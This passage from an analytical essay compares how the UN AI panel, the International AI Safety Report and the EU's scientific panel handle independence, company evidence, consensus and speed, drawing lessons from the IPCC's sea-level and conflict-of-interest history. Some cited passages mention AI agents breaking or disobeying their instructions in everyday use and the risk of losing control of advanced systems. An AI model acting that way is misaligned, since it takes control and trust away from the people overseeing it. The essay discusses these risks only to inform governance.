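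Salvaggio's own article contains evidence that the definition did not lead the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI to overlook human decisions. He quotes a passage in which the panel calls design and deployment decisions the primary drivers of harm. The panel also wrote that private firms make many of the decisions about training data, safeguards and release. His worry is more persuasive as a prediction about readers, since an official who needs a definition may copy the panel's without reading the passage on design. He is less persuasive when he traces the wording to Bengio's concern with existential risk, because forty members broadly agreed to the text and the OECD had removed human designers from its own definition in 2023, before the panel existed.

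### One opinion or two

Bengio's leading role in both the Safety Report and the UN Panel matters most where the two assess the same questions. Suppose each body has an even chance of noticing that a regulator's threat model is wrong. The chance that both miss the error is one in four if they judge independently, but one in two if the UN Panel adopts the Safety Report's conclusions, which is no better than having the Safety Report alone.

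The relationship between the Safety Report and the UN Panel lies between these cases, and on frontier risks it is close. Two of the Safety Report's senior advisers, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, also sit on the panel. The panel cites the 2026 Safety Report for its account of the evidence dilemma and for the claims that assurance of safety largely depends on developers' goodwill and that governance instruments are fragmented and insufficient. The panel's account of the evidence dilemma is therefore not independent confirmation of the Safety Report's.

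The UN Panel still has more opportunity to disagree than this overlap suggests. Bengio has final responsibility for the Safety Report, but on the UN Panel he shares the chair with Ressa and needs the broad agreement of 38 other members. Many of them work on subjects far from loss of control, such as children's rights, African languages or digital health. If they accept a claim from the Safety Report after a real discussion, their acceptance is some evidence for it. How much depends on whether they examined the claim themselves or deferred to colleagues who know the field. Outsiders cannot easily find out which happened.

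The two bodies have also divided the work, since the Safety Report narrowed its scope in 2026 partly to complement the UN Panel. Regulators therefore receive assessments of frontier risks from two bodies with much in common, and assessments of many other harms mainly from the UN Panel. A proper second opinion on either group of risks would have to come from scientists who did not help write the first assessment.

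### Who picks the members

The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, drew up the shortlist for the UN Panel. According to his *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members*, three UN bodies reviewed the candidates: the International Telecommunication Union, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies. The resolution asked for expertise, a mix of disciplines, and a balance of regions and genders, with no more than two people of the same nationality or affiliation. About 65 people applied for each seat, so many probably met the criteria, and the final choice must have rested on judgement.

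The General Assembly voted on the 40 names as a single list, with 117 states in favour and two, the United States and Paraguay, against. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 members did not vote. Ukraine supported the panel but objected to Russia's nominee, Andrei Neznamov, because of his links with Russian institutions, including a management post at a leading state-owned bank. Because there was only one vote, Ukraine could not vote against him without also voting against the other 39.

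The United States called the panel a significant overreach of the UN's mandate. According to the Associated Press' *UN approves science panel on AI impact*, its representative also complained about the "nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the members, and warned that authoritarian regimes might influence international bodies. A more open selection would probably not have won the American vote, since the administration rejected any UN role in governing AI. But many of the leading developers are American, and the complaint gives their government a stated reason to dismiss what the panel finds about them.

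Oweke writes that governments agreed much more readily that the panel should be independent of large technology companies. Yet four of its forty members work mainly for American ones. According to the United Nations' *Panel Members*, Girmaw Abebe Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, Joëlle Barral leads AI research and healthcare innovation at Google DeepMind, Maximilian Nickel is a research director at Meta, and Silvio Savarese is chief scientist at Salesforce. Others have commercial posts elsewhere, including Neznamov, a managing director at Sberbank, and Román Orús, who co-founded the Spanish firm Multiverse Computing.

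The four members from companies bring knowledge that the panel would struggle to get otherwise. Much of what companies know about building and testing advanced systems never appears in journals, and a researcher inside a company may spot a naive claim at once. Four people out of forty cannot outvote the rest, but a panel that works by broad agreement rarely votes, so four determined members might still soften a sentence about company conduct. No evidence has emerged that they did.

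The EU Panel's rules would exclude all four, because members may not be employed by an AI provider, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence, at any time during their term. This ban has gaps too. AI research relies heavily on industry funding, as Oweke notes, and a professor whose university laboratory depends on a company's grants may have no personal contract with the company. The rules address such ties by requiring members to declare any interest that others might reasonably think compromises them, including relevant circumstances of close family members.

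The ban also does not cover members' dependence on the Commission, which selects them, appoints the chair and vice-chair on the panel's recommendation, and can dismiss members who break the rules. The AI Office and the Commission's research centre run the secretariat, which manages conflicts of interest and must agree to the panel's rules of procedure. A member who wanted to tell the AI Office that its whole approach was wrong might worry about whether their two-year term would be renewed. The Safety Report avoids this problem by letting the chair choose the writers, while the governments' nominees advise, but this makes its independence depend heavily on the chair's judgement.

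### Money and interests

The General Assembly created the UN Panel without new money. It asked the Secretary-General to find secretariat support within existing resources and encouraged states, companies and foundations to make voluntary contributions. According to a UN transcript, a South African journalist asked Guterres how the UN could support the panel while warning that it might run out of money by July. He replied that he was sure funding could be found for a purpose of global interest.

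The July report lists as donors the governments of Germany, Japan and Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private philanthropic fund with roots in the technology industry. The panel's secretariat wrote that the panel could not have carried out its responsibilities without them. Tucker and colleagues point out that the report does not state any amounts or conditions, or how much was given in cash and how much in kind. The resolution requires that contributions be public, and a list of names barely meets that requirement. Without these details, readers cannot tell whether the panel relies on one donor for most of its funding, whose withdrawal could stop its work, or whether some donors gave only minor help, such as lending a meeting room.

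Tucker and colleagues stress that the gaps are not evidence of capture. They want donors to contribute to a common pool, so that no government's money pays for a particular report, and a firmer separation between the scientists and the secretariat. The UN's digital office coordinates the secretariat, raises the money and has its own policy aims. However, members promise, as UN experts, not to accept instructions from any government or other source, and the staff who help with drafting answer to the panel on content. The UN says the secretariat does not direct the scientific work.

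The resolution requires candidates to disclose all financial, professional and personal conflicts of interest when nominated, and members to keep doing so after appointment, but it does not require anyone to publish the disclosures. Tucker and colleagues found no individual declarations in the July report. For comparison, they cite the European Medicines Agency, which keeps a searchable public database, the World Health Organization, which discloses members' interests ahead of meetings and reports, and the IPCC, which has a standing committee that reviews confidential forms. They recommend published, itemised declarations and rules on when a member must step aside.

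The IPCC had published four major assessments before a crisis led it to adopt a conflict-of-interest policy. Its 2007 report had wrongly stated that Himalayan glaciers could disappear by 2035, and early in 2010 the mistake became a public scandal. The UN and the IPCC asked the InterAcademy Council, which represented national science academies, to review the IPCC's procedures. In *Climate Change Assessments* (2010), the council judged the process successful overall but recommended several reforms, including a rigorous conflict-of-interest policy for everyone directly involved in preparing reports. Governments adopted a policy in 2011.

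Under the IPCC's policy, an author who could gain from a conclusion has a conflict of interest, which the IPCC must manage. A strong opinion alone is not a conflict, and the IPCC tries to deal with such opinions by putting people with different perspectives on the same team. This distinction is useful for the UN Panel, whose report includes a passage on the benefits and dangers of open models that mentions Meta's Llama, Google's Gemma and Sberbank's GigaChat. Three Panel members work for the companies that make these models, and a rule on stepping aside would settle whether they should help to write or review such a passage.

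Bengio's fear of losing control over advanced AI is mainly an opinion, although the line between opinion and interest is blurred because he is also co-president of LawZero, a non-profit that works on safer AI and may attract more support when people worry about dangerous AI. Declaration forms cannot correct an opinion that a whole group shares, so that requires a varied membership. Experts are more likely to leave a regulator's threat model unchallenged because they share it than because someone paid them to. The conflict-of-interest policy that the IPCC adopted in 2011 therefore addresses the smaller part of the problem for the argument that assessment bodies correct threat models, though it is the part that opponents find easiest to exploit.

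### Evidence from the companies under assessment

All three AI bodies depend on companies for much of what they know about the most advanced models. The UN Panel warns that developers largely design the safety evaluations of their own systems, and that government experts mostly receive the test results developers choose to share. Tucker and colleagues accept this warning but accuse the panel of ignoring it. They argue that the panel's claims about AI's capabilities rest heavily on evidence from developers or people close to them, including benchmark scores and an estimate of how quickly the tasks AI agents can complete are getting longer. They say the panel should have explained how it corrected for this.

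The sources of evidence vary in how close they are to developers. The panel took many of its benchmark scores from Epoch AI, a research group, and its figures on task length from METR, a non-profit that evaluates models. Neither sells a frontier model, but both can study only the models that companies let them use. Other evidence comes directly from the companies. To illustrate malicious use, the panel cites Anthropic's account of an espionage campaign that used its AI. Bengio and colleagues rely on AI companies' security analyses for evidence that state-associated groups use AI tools in cyber operations. They also report that several companies added safeguards to new models in 2025, after the companies' tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

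Such statements deserve some trust, because a company that admits its product might help to make a weapon risks losing customers and inviting regulation. Salvaggio would reply that warnings about terrifying power also advertise the product. An assessor therefore cannot correct for company bias by always assuming that the danger is greater than the company says. The company might be overstating or understating the danger, so the assessor would have to explain each correction.

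Developers' choice of what to test is a bigger obstacle to finding a mistaken threat model. If a developer tests whether its model helps with biological weapons but not whether long conversations worsen depression, it will publish results only on biological weapons, and a panel will have none from it on depression to synthesise. Developers also base their choice of tests partly on what regulators require, and the EU's Code of Practice requires them to assess four named risks. A regulator's threat model could therefore shape the companies' tests, then the published evidence and finally the panel's assessment. The regulator could then read that assessment as independent confirmation that it had chosen the right risks.

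Research from outside the companies can break this circle. The UN Panel's passage on chatbots and mental health uses surveys of users, court cases over suicides, and studies that found harmful responses in 9% of interactions. Its material on language draws on academic work, including a finding that machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, turned smallpox into syphilis. These harms do not fit a theory that ties grave danger to the most advanced models. The panel could report them because researchers could study them with ordinary access to a product, without its maker's cooperation. Outsiders have much more trouble studying how a company's unreleased models behave, or how often its agents break their instructions in everyday use.

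Climate assessors depend less on industry for evidence than AI assessors do, because weather services, space agencies and universities collect most of the data that the IPCC uses. The IPCC could also tighten its rules on sources more easily than an AI panel could. Its mistaken glacier date came from a report by the environmental group WWF that had not gone through scientific peer review, and the InterAcademy Council recommended stricter handling of such material. An AI panel that accepted only peer-reviewed work would have little to say about models released in the past year. Under the UK government's procedures for the Safety Report, writers may cite sources that are not peer-reviewed but are asked to cite only high-quality ones.

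Companies can comment as well as supply data. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI were among the reviewers of the 2026 Safety Report, along with many civil society groups. The writers decided which comments to accept. This kind of review catches factual errors, and the published list of reviewers shows who could object, though not what objections they made.

Only the EU Panel has a legal route to documents that companies would prefer to keep private. The member in charge of a task may ask the AI Office to demand information from a developer if at least a third of the panel agrees (20 people on a panel of 60). The member must show that the task cannot be done without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then weighs the request against the developer's trade secrets and decides within two weeks. If it agrees, only the member in charge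 and the contributors to the task may see the documents, and only for a limited time.

Under this route, the panel needs the regulator's consent to get its best evidence. The AI Office has good reason to help when a member suspects that a developer has broken the rules, but less reason when the documents might show that developers cause serious harm even while obeying them. The regulation also allows requests only for the panel's official tasks under the Act, such as advising on the classification of models, so a general inquiry into the Act's assumptions may not qualify. The other two AI bodies would still gain a good deal from a similar power, since neither can compel a company to hand over anything.

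### Why more independence can cost influence

A panel that refused all government money, company staff and company data would be very independent, but its reports might be uninformed, late or irrelevant. David Cash and colleagues explained why this is a problem in *Knowledge Systems for Sustainable Development* (2003), a study of how science reaches decision-makers on matters such as water management and air pollution. They argued that information is likely to influence action only if the people concerned see it as credible, salient and legitimate. Credible information rests on adequate evidence and argument. Salient information is relevant to the decisions people face. Legitimate information comes from a process that people regard as fair, unbiased and respectful of their differing values and interests.

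Increasing one of these qualities can reduce another. If officials help write the questions, the answers will bear on their decisions, but other scientists may suspect political influence. If a panel admits many countries and viewpoints, more governments will regard the process as fair, but the panel may have fewer specialists and take longer. Strict scientific review makes a report more credible but may delay it until after the decision. Cash and colleagues also observed that different audiences apply different standards, so an arrangement that reassures one government can alarm another.

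The negotiations over the UN Panel followed this pattern. According to Oweke, developing countries wanted governments to have a light guiding role in the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries strongly opposed any channel for government influence. Developing countries were mainly defending the panel's legitimacy, and richer countries its credibility. The Assembly settled the dispute with a vague resolution that left the panel to write its own rules. By contrast, the IPCC's member governments decide its rules on conflicts of interest, drafting and approval in a plenary meeting. Its assessment cycles last six to seven years.

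The EU Panel is at the salient end because its advice goes straight to officials who can act on it, on questions those officials have asked. This closeness makes it the AI body most likely to receive an answer, but also the least likely to raise a question the AI Office would rather avoid. The UN Panel can raise such questions, but no official is waiting for its reply. Its thematic briefs help with timing, although Oweke notes that they undergo less scientific scrutiny than the annual report. Before the Assembly settled the panel's terms, the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative (2025) proposed that working groups publish preliminary drafts as soon as they had approved them. Early publication would make the panel more useful in a fast-moving field, but it would also give opponents more unfinished work to attack.

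A panel can publish how it selects topics, weighs company evidence and handles dissent with little or no trade-off, because it keeps control over its findings. Publishing these procedures makes the panel easier for scientists to check and for governments to accept. When the Assembly appointed the UN Panel's members in February 2026, the United Kingdom urged them to agree on such procedures and make them public. Five months later, after the first report had come out, Tucker and colleagues were still asking for them.

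## Consensus: what agreement costs in content and in time

The corrective argument's third premise is that an assessment body will state an unwelcome finding in time. Such bodies mostly work by consensus, which means they look for a text that all or nearly all members accept, even if some of them believe something different. Members who disagree can usually reach consensus by choosing a vaguer word or leaving out the disputed point. Either choice can weaken a warning, and the discussions take time.

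The IPCC offers the best evidence on both costs, because researchers have compared the projections in its older reports with what happened next.

### The sea-level range of 2007

In 2007 the IPCC projected that sea level would rise by 18 to 59 cm by 2100. The range covered the expansion of seawater as it warms, the melting of mountain glaciers, and gradual changes in the ice sheets of Greenland and Antarctica. The IPCC assumed that ice would keep flowing from those sheets into the ocean at about its recent rate, without accelerating.

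But the ice had already accelerated in places. In early 2002 a large section of the Larsen B ice shelf on the Antarctic Peninsula broke up, and the glaciers behind it began discharging ice faster. Models at the time captured neither the collapse nor its effect on the glaciers. This mattered because the West Antarctic ice sheet holds enough ice to raise sea level by about 5 metres.

In *The Limits of Consensus*, Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2007) argued that the IPCC's emphasis on agreement draws attention to the expected outcome, and that policymakers then fix on whatever number the summary contains. In the excerpt that Grist published, they note that the IPCC's 2007 sea-level range was narrower than its 2001 range and that its upper end was lower. A reader of the table could have concluded that scientists had become more certain and less worried, when observations had made them less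 sure about the ice sheets.

Five IPCC scientists, including Susan Solomon, who had co-chaired the physical science group, called this criticism misleading in *A closer look at the IPCC report* (Solomon, Alley and colleagues, 2008). They pointed to sentences in the summary warning that faster ice flow could add to the rise. Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues (2008) answered in *Response* that readers notice numbers in a prominent table but often ignore written qualifications, and that people frequently cited the 59 cm maximum without any. The dispute was about how people read the summary, since both sides agreed on what it contained. The critics were probably right on this point, because an engineer choosing the height of a sea wall needs a number.

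*Climate change prediction* (Brysse, Oreskes and colleagues, 2013) lists three other options the authors had: using the ice models with a warning about their flaws, printing several rough estimates side by side, or labelling their range a probable lower bound. They considered the rough estimates, but some of that work had not yet passed peer review. Some of them later said they had made the best judgement possible at the time. According to RealClimate (2010), a blog written by climate scientists, several broad assessments, including one by the Dutch Delta Commission, had concluded within about three years that sea-level rise by 2100 could exceed one metre. A planner who had relied on 59 cm would have had to raise the upper limit by about 70%.

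It is less clear that the pursuit of agreement caused the omission. O'Reilly, Oreskes and Oppenheimer (2012), in *The rapid disintegration of projections*, analysed IPCC documents and interviewed scientists about how they had worked together. The 2001 authors had judged the West Antarctic ice sheet stable for the coming century and had given a highly uncertain figure for the longer term. O'Reilly and colleagues found that the 2007 authors abandoned this position mainly because of new data. New writing teams and a new chapter structure then made it harder to agree on a replacement.

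*On the rapid disintegration of projections* (Curry, 2012) reprints parts of the study, including the finding that the interviewees never mentioned pressure to reach a consensus. They gave no number because they did not agree on one, which counts against the simplest explanation, that they settled on a falsely low number to keep the peace.

Other IPCC teams dealt with disagreement differently. The team assessing climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide, published the full spread of plausible values with probabilities. The working group on impacts gave a range for the ice sheets' long-term contribution to sea level. Curry, a climate scientist who has often criticised the IPCC, faults the 2001 report for overconfidence and the 2007 report for failing to explain clearly why the earlier estimate had been removed. A regulator may easily take the removal of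 a figure as reassurance.

### Do assessors lean towards caution?

One omission could be chance, so Brysse and colleagues asked whether assessors' errors tend to run in one direction. They reviewed published comparisons of IPCC projections with later observations. Between 2008 and 2011, they also interviewed scientists who had studied or assessed the ozone layer and the West Antarctic ice sheet.

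Most of the errors they found were underestimates. In 2001 the IPCC projected an average sea-level rise of less than 2 mm a year, but from 1993 to 2006 the sea rose by 3.3 mm a year. Arctic summer sea ice shrank faster than any model in the 2007 report had simulated. Warming stayed within the range projected in 2001, and the IPCC's statements about hurricanes were close to those of a later expert review. The main overestimate was of temperature, in the first report in 1990.

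Brysse and colleagues call this pattern "erring on the side of least drama". They argue that scientists demand more evidence for an alarming conclusion than for an unsurprising one, because their profession values restraint and false alarms do damage. In February 1992, NASA scientists warned that an ozone hole could open over the Arctic that spring. The late winter was warmer than they expected, and no hole appeared. Newspapers accused the agency of crying wolf, and a spokesman said it would issue no further press release until it had "a complete story to tell". Neil Harris, an ozone chemist who contributed to two IPCC reports, told the researchers that every report had given too little emphasis to the more extreme possibilities.

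Brysse and colleagues also suggest that groups are more prone to this caution than individuals, and that consensus tends to remove the dramatic possibilities in particular. If so, an assessment body would be worse at issuing warnings than its own members. But their evidence for this comes mainly from the ice-sheet case, and they call for more research. The comparisons they reviewed use overlapping data, and sea level accounts for much of the underestimation.

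The climate modeller Gavin Schmidt (2019), in *The best case for worst case scenarios*, calls the evidence "weak tea". He points out that some scientists have readily predicted the imminent loss of Arctic sea ice or a period of global cooling, and that their colleagues objected because the claims had little physical basis. He thinks the IPCC's mistakes reflect a preference for quantitative over qualitative reasoning, which leads scientists to leave out what they cannot calculate, whether or not it is alarming.

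Schmidt's explanation fits the 2007 omission at least as well as a fear of drama does, since the authors excluded the process that their models could not simulate. If AI assessors fear drama, they will understate the risk of losing control of advanced systems. If they instead prefer what they can count, they will write at length about benchmark scores and briefly about harms that nobody has measured, including slow, undramatic ones such as a chatbot's effect on lonely users.

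Herrando-Pérez, Bradshaw and colleagues (2019), in *Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments*, looked for caution in the IPCC's wording by counting the fixed terms it uses to express certainty. They counted 3,191 in its 2013 report on physical science. "Confidence" terms have five grades, from very low to very high, and reflect the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees. "Likelihood" terms stand for ranges of probability. In the report's Summary for Policymakers, 59% of the confidence terms were low to medium, and 58% of the likelihood terms were "likely" or "unlikely", which are among the weaker terms on the scale. The highest grades made up at most 8% of the terms in any part of the text.

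"Statistical Language Backs Conservatism in Climate-Change Assessments" counts the terms that the IPCC's Fifth Assessment Report uses to express certainty. It calls their tone remarkably conservative, given how strongly scientists agree that people are warming the planet, and attributes this to the IPCC's own guidelines, the complexity of the research and political attacks on climate science. However, word counts cannot show that the IPCC was too cautious. That would require checking whether outcomes it called "likely" came true more often than the term implies.

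The count also misses some of the firmest findings. *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010) allows authors to state overwhelmingly supported findings as facts, with no certainty term. Authors may also omit the confidence grade when they give a likelihood and their confidence is high. Herrando-Pérez and colleagues' average therefore understates the IPCC authors' average certainty about everything in the report.

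### What agreement buys

In the IPCC's defence, it has learned to report extreme cases. Mastrandrea and colleagues told authors to provide information on the tails of a distribution, the improbable outcomes at either end, because risk depends on the size of the consequences as well as their probability. The IPCC's 2021 report on physical science followed this advice. Under very high emissions, it gave a likely sea-level rise of roughly 0.6 to 1 metre by 2100, but added that it could not rule out a rise approaching 2 metres because scientists understood the ice sheets so poorly. The IPCC's *Co-sponsored Workshop on High-Impact Events and Earth System Tipping Points* (2026) suggests that its scientists were still working on such cases with the World Climate Research Programme in November 2025.

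A body that works by consensus can therefore report an alarming possibility that few of its members think probable. But 14 years passed between the 2007 sea-level range and the 2021 addition. Planners could often wait that long because the sea rises by only a few millimetres a year, whereas an AI regulator may have much less time.

Agreement also gives a finding political weight. Despite their criticism, Oppenheimer and colleagues credit the IPCC's first report with helping to bring about negotiations on the UN climate convention, and its second with contributing to the Kyoto Protocol. They thought that by 2007 exploring uncertainty fully had become more useful than further consensus, because the IPCC had already established the general credibility of climate science. No AI body has done the same for its field, so by this reasoning the AI bodies may still need broad agreement to establish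 credibility, as the IPCC did in 1990.

In *Scientific Consensus-seeking*, Hulme considers whether authority depends on unanimity, as many of the IPCC's defenders and opponents have assumed. Opponents have argued that if good science leads everyone to the same conclusion, a single dissenter is enough to discredit a report. But Hulme describes an experiment in which similarly qualified experts reached quite different conclusions from identical data. He also notes that courts and parliaments keep their authority although they decide by majority. On this view, a panel might gain trust by publishing its minority opinions, which would show that it treats dissent fairly. The IPCC's rules already allow formal minority reports on a Summary for Policymakers, but members rarely write them.

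The comparison with courts is imperfect because a court can enforce its ruling on the losing side, whereas a government can ignore a scientific panel, and a published minority opinion gives it a respectable reason to do so. This is a good argument for seeking agreement on findings when the evidence is strong. But when the evidence is thin and the possible harm is severe, agreement is likely to rest on vague wording.

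### Forty members and one word

Suppose a panel of 40 experts must estimate the probability that AI agents will cause a catastrophe within ten years. After reading the same studies, 30 say 1% and the other 10 say 20%. They use the IPCC's likelihood scale, whose terms overlap, so anything "very unlikely" is also "unlikely".

| Term | Probability | Members who could sign |
|---|---|---|
| Unlikely | 0–33% | 40 |
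| Very unlikely | 0–10% | 30 |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% | 30 |

Suppose "unlikely" is the only estimate that every panel member will sign. Each member has been honest, but a reader cannot tell whether the panel puts the probability at 1%, 20% or 30%, even though no member believes it is 30%.

The difference could decide what a regulator does. Suppose a new rule would cost €1 billion and would certainly prevent a catastrophe that would do €50 billion of damage. The rule is worth its cost if the probability of catastrophe is above 2%. The panel's median estimate is 1%, so a regulator who uses the median rejects the rule. The mean is (30 × 1% + 10 × 20%) ÷ 40, or 5.75%, so a regulator who uses the mean adopts it. Some statisticians prefer to convert the estimates to odds and take their geometric mean (the fortieth root of their product), which gives a probability of about 2.2%, just above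 the threshold. A regulator who has only the word "unlikely" knows that the expected damage is somewhere between nothing and €16.5 billion.

None of these averages is automatically right. The mean overstates the danger if the ten worried members are repeating speculation, but even the mean may be too low if they are the only members who have studied AI agents closely. A regulator needs to know who the ten are and what they think the others have missed. They might believe that agents will disobey instructions in everyday use as they have in laboratories, while the other 30 doubt it. The regulator could then order a study of agents in everyday use, which it would not think to do if it were given only an average or the word "unlikely".

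Under the IPCC's rules, the panel might not report even "unlikely". Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors to assign a likelihood only when their confidence is high. A divided panel with weak evidence would instead report something like "limited evidence, medium agreement". The regulator would have no probability to work with, much like readers of the 2007 report who wanted a figure for rapid ice flow.

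Mastrandrea and colleagues offer a partial remedy in the same guidance. They warn that groups tend to converge on one view and become overconfident in it, and suggest that authors write down their own estimates before any discussion. An AI panel could publish those estimates with a paragraph on why they differ. Politicians could then quote whichever estimate suited them, but a vague word is even easier to exploit because everyone can claim it supports them.

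### Dissent in the AI bodies

Disagreement is a bigger problem for AI panels than for the IPCC. At a public discussion in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Why science metters in global AI governance* (2026), Bengio said that AI scientists, perhaps unlike climate scientists, do not always agree on what to expect or how to interpret existing research. He compared the gravest AI risks to climate tipping points, for which there is too little past evidence to be sure. He argued that policymakers should pay attention to clues about a potentially catastrophic risk even without proof.

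At the same event, Anne Bouverot, France's special envoy for AI, gave an example of why the disagreements matter. If AI will eliminate jobs, governments might consider a universal basic income, and if it will change jobs, they should pay for retraining. A panel split between these forecasts could agree that AI will affect many jobs, but that would not help a minister choose between the two policies.

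The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes its mandate as documenting both consensus and disagreements. In July 2026 it published its Preliminary Report as a "broad consensus" and noted that no member was expected to endorse every point. Tucker and colleagues complain that the panel smoothed over its disagreements. They want it to publish its threshold for declaring consensus, explain how it handles minority positions, and use calibrated terms for the strength of the evidence.

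The panel warned of dramatic risks even though its members had to agree. It wrote that the gap between AI's capabilities and the methods for managing its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", and that there is no scientific guarantee that AI agents will obey instructions. These warnings show little tendency toward least drama. However, the word "may" leaves the probability of catastrophe open, so all 40 members in the invented example could have signed the first warning. If members of the real panel were similarly divided, a regulator could not learn that from this wording.

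The rules for the Safety Report do not require agreement. For the first edition, the UK government told the chair and secretariat to seek consensus among the government-nominated Expert Advisory Panel. If the panel could not agree, the chair would decide the substance. Advisers who still disagreed with a near-final draft could have their views noted in a footnote or an appendix. These rules covered only the first report, and the government planned to update them before later editions. In the 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues state that the writing team, led by the chair, had full discretion over the content and that the advisers gave only technical feedback.

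With the chair in charge, no single government's nominee can block a warning. This also gives the chair's own opinions more influence, and the footnote is a weak safeguard against that. Under the rules, the governments' nominees could use it, but the scientists who drafted the text could not. A writer who thought the chair had exaggerated or played down a risk would have had to persuade him, resign or complain in public.

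Bengio and colleagues sometimes present disagreement openly. For example, they write that AI progress up to 2030 could plateau, continue at its current pace or accelerate dramatically. This is honest but excludes almost nothing. To give policymakers something more specific, they added scenarios and forecasts based on work by the OECD and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to make predictions more accurate. A spread of numerical forecasts would show the views of the divided panel's ten dissenters as well as those of its majority.

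The EU Panel needs only a simple majority to issue a qualified alert, but if a quarter of its members were worried, they could not issue one on their own. They could publish their concerns individually, but the Commission would then be hearing from 15 scientists rather than from its official panel.

Hulme cites a test for when agreement is good evidence of knowledge: the experts should share standards of evidence, different kinds of evidence should point the same way, and the experts should come from diverse backgrounds. The UN Panel does well on diversity, but a specialist in children's rights and an expert in machine learning may have quite different standards of evidence. Agreement between them is hard to reach, but it is stronger evidence if they agree on something specific.

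### Speed against scrutiny

The IPCC published its first five assessments in 1990, 1995, 2001, 2007 and 2013. Much of the time between them goes into review. According to slides from UCAR, a consortium of American universities that study the atmosphere, the outline of the 2007 report on physical science dates from November 2003 and governments accepted the finished text in February 2007. The 152 lead authors took the drafts through two rounds of review and received more than 30,000 comments, many of them from over 650 individual experts. The current cycle has a similar schedule. Governments agreed the outlines in February 2025, according to the IPCC, and experts could comment on the first draft of the physical science report from August to October 2026, in the first of several review stages (IPCC 2026).

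The 2007 report took 39 months from outline to acceptance. On the same timetable, an AI report that came out in December 2026 would have had its outline fixed in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit that led to the Safety Report.

The UN Panel cites a study which found that the length of software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubles every four to seven months. The table below shows how much longer those tasks would become over three periods if the pace held steady.

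| Period | Growth if doubling takes 7 months | Growth if doubling takes 4 months |
|---|---|---|
| 39 months, from outline to acceptance of the IPCC's 2007 science report | 48-fold | 860-fold |
| 13 months, between the two editions of the Safety Report | 3.6-fold | 9.5-fold |
| 3 months, from the UN Panel's first meeting to its July report | 1.3-fold | 1.7-fold |

Bengio and colleagues recorded growth near the low end for a single year, writing in February 2026 that agents could reliably complete some programming tasks of about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year before. The ability to complete longer tasks does not translate directly into greater danger. Many findings, such as those on fake nude images or the lack of AI tools in African languages, would still be useful after three years, but findings about what the newest models can do would not, and the EU's training threshold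 depends on them.

Annual reports are a compromise between speed and review. Specialists comment on early drafts of the Safety Report, and then governments' nominees, senior advisers, companies and civil society groups review a combined draft. The UN Panel's thematic briefs, such as the one on AI agents in September 2026, are faster but less reviewed. Velasco and colleagues write that emerging fields need faster reporting than traditional panels have yet developed. In 2007, Oppenheimer and colleagues similarly proposed limiting full climate assessments to no more than one a decade, with short reports on special risks from smaller teams, which might compete. For AI, competing teams could also supply the second opinion that bodies with overlapping members struggle to give.

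Speed also has risks. NASA's 1992 warning about the ozone layer was quick and reasonable, but critics still used it against the agency when the weather changed. A mistake in a hurried brief on AI could give hostile governments a reason to dismiss the UN Panel's later findings. Long review doesn't always prevent mistakes, and the IPCC's 2007 report on impacts gave the wrong date for the disappearance of Himalayan glaciers. But a body that reports annually can correct an error within months, while the next IPCC assessment may be six years away.

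Dedicated staff can also make up for some lost time. Soumya Swaminathan, a former chief scientist of the World Health Organization, said at the February event that she and her colleagues had to review a couple of hundred publications every day during the pandemic. The UN Panel's members have other jobs, so the panel would need a much larger staff to work at a similar pace.

### The evidence dilemma

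The evidence dilemma, in which governments either act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late, is more severe in AI than in many fields. As Bengio pointed out in February, studies that involve people take months, and AI's capabilities keep advancing meanwhile. By the time researchers have measured how a chatbot affects its users, the company may have replaced it.

The same dilemma affects how assessors word a finding. Mastrandrea and colleagues note that authors can guard against either a false alarm or a missed danger, and that each choice emphasises different information. Scientists usually guard against false alarms, and for good reason, since other researchers will build on what they publish. A regulator may have the opposite priority, as in the example of the €1 billion rule, where a false alarm wastes €1 billion and a missed danger costs €50 billion. An assessor who reports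 only what is well established has therefore chosen to guard against false alarms, which is part of the regulator's decision.

In 2025 this problem became an open dispute about "evidence-based" AI policy. Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued in *Advancing Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* that scientific understanding should inform policy, and that policy should help produce evidence faster. They recommended that governments encourage testing before release, require more openness from developers, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who examine models.

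Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell replied to calls of this kind in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. They agreed that evidence is irreplaceable, but warned that a high standard of proof leads governments to systematically neglect certain risks, such as those that are hard to measure or have no precedent. They also pointed out that tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s called for more evidence to delay regulation. They concluded that the first aim of AI regulation should be to help people identify, study and debate the risks, and listed 15 goals for doing so.

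Both papers want rules that require evidence to be disclosed. Such rules also make the dilemma less severe, because a government that requires companies to report incidents loses little if the feared danger turns out to be small. The papers mainly disagree about what a government should do about a serious risk while the evidence is still missing. If the regulator bears the burden of proof, a company can avoid a rule by not studying the harm. But requiring the company to prove safety could delay a useful product for years over an imagined danger, because no developer can prove that something will never happen.

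Science cannot settle where the burden of proof should lie, because the answer depends on how much a society minds each kind of mistake. Assessors can make the choice easier by stating which evidence is missing, who could collect it and how long that would take. A regulator may reasonably wait six months for a study, but waiting amounts to a decision not to regulate if the study would take ten years or if the only useful data are held by a company that refuses to share them. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the group that wrote the 2026 Safety Report, which makes no policy recommendations, so they could agree on its account of the evidence without agreeing on where the burden of proof should lie.

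## Political review of summaries

The corrective argument's fourth premise is that findings survive government review. The hardest test of this premise is the IPCC's process, in which governments approve its summaries line by line. At a session in Berlin in April 2014, governments removed figures that the authors thought essential, and several people in the room later described what had happened. None of the three AI bodies has a comparable stage.

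### How governments approve a summary

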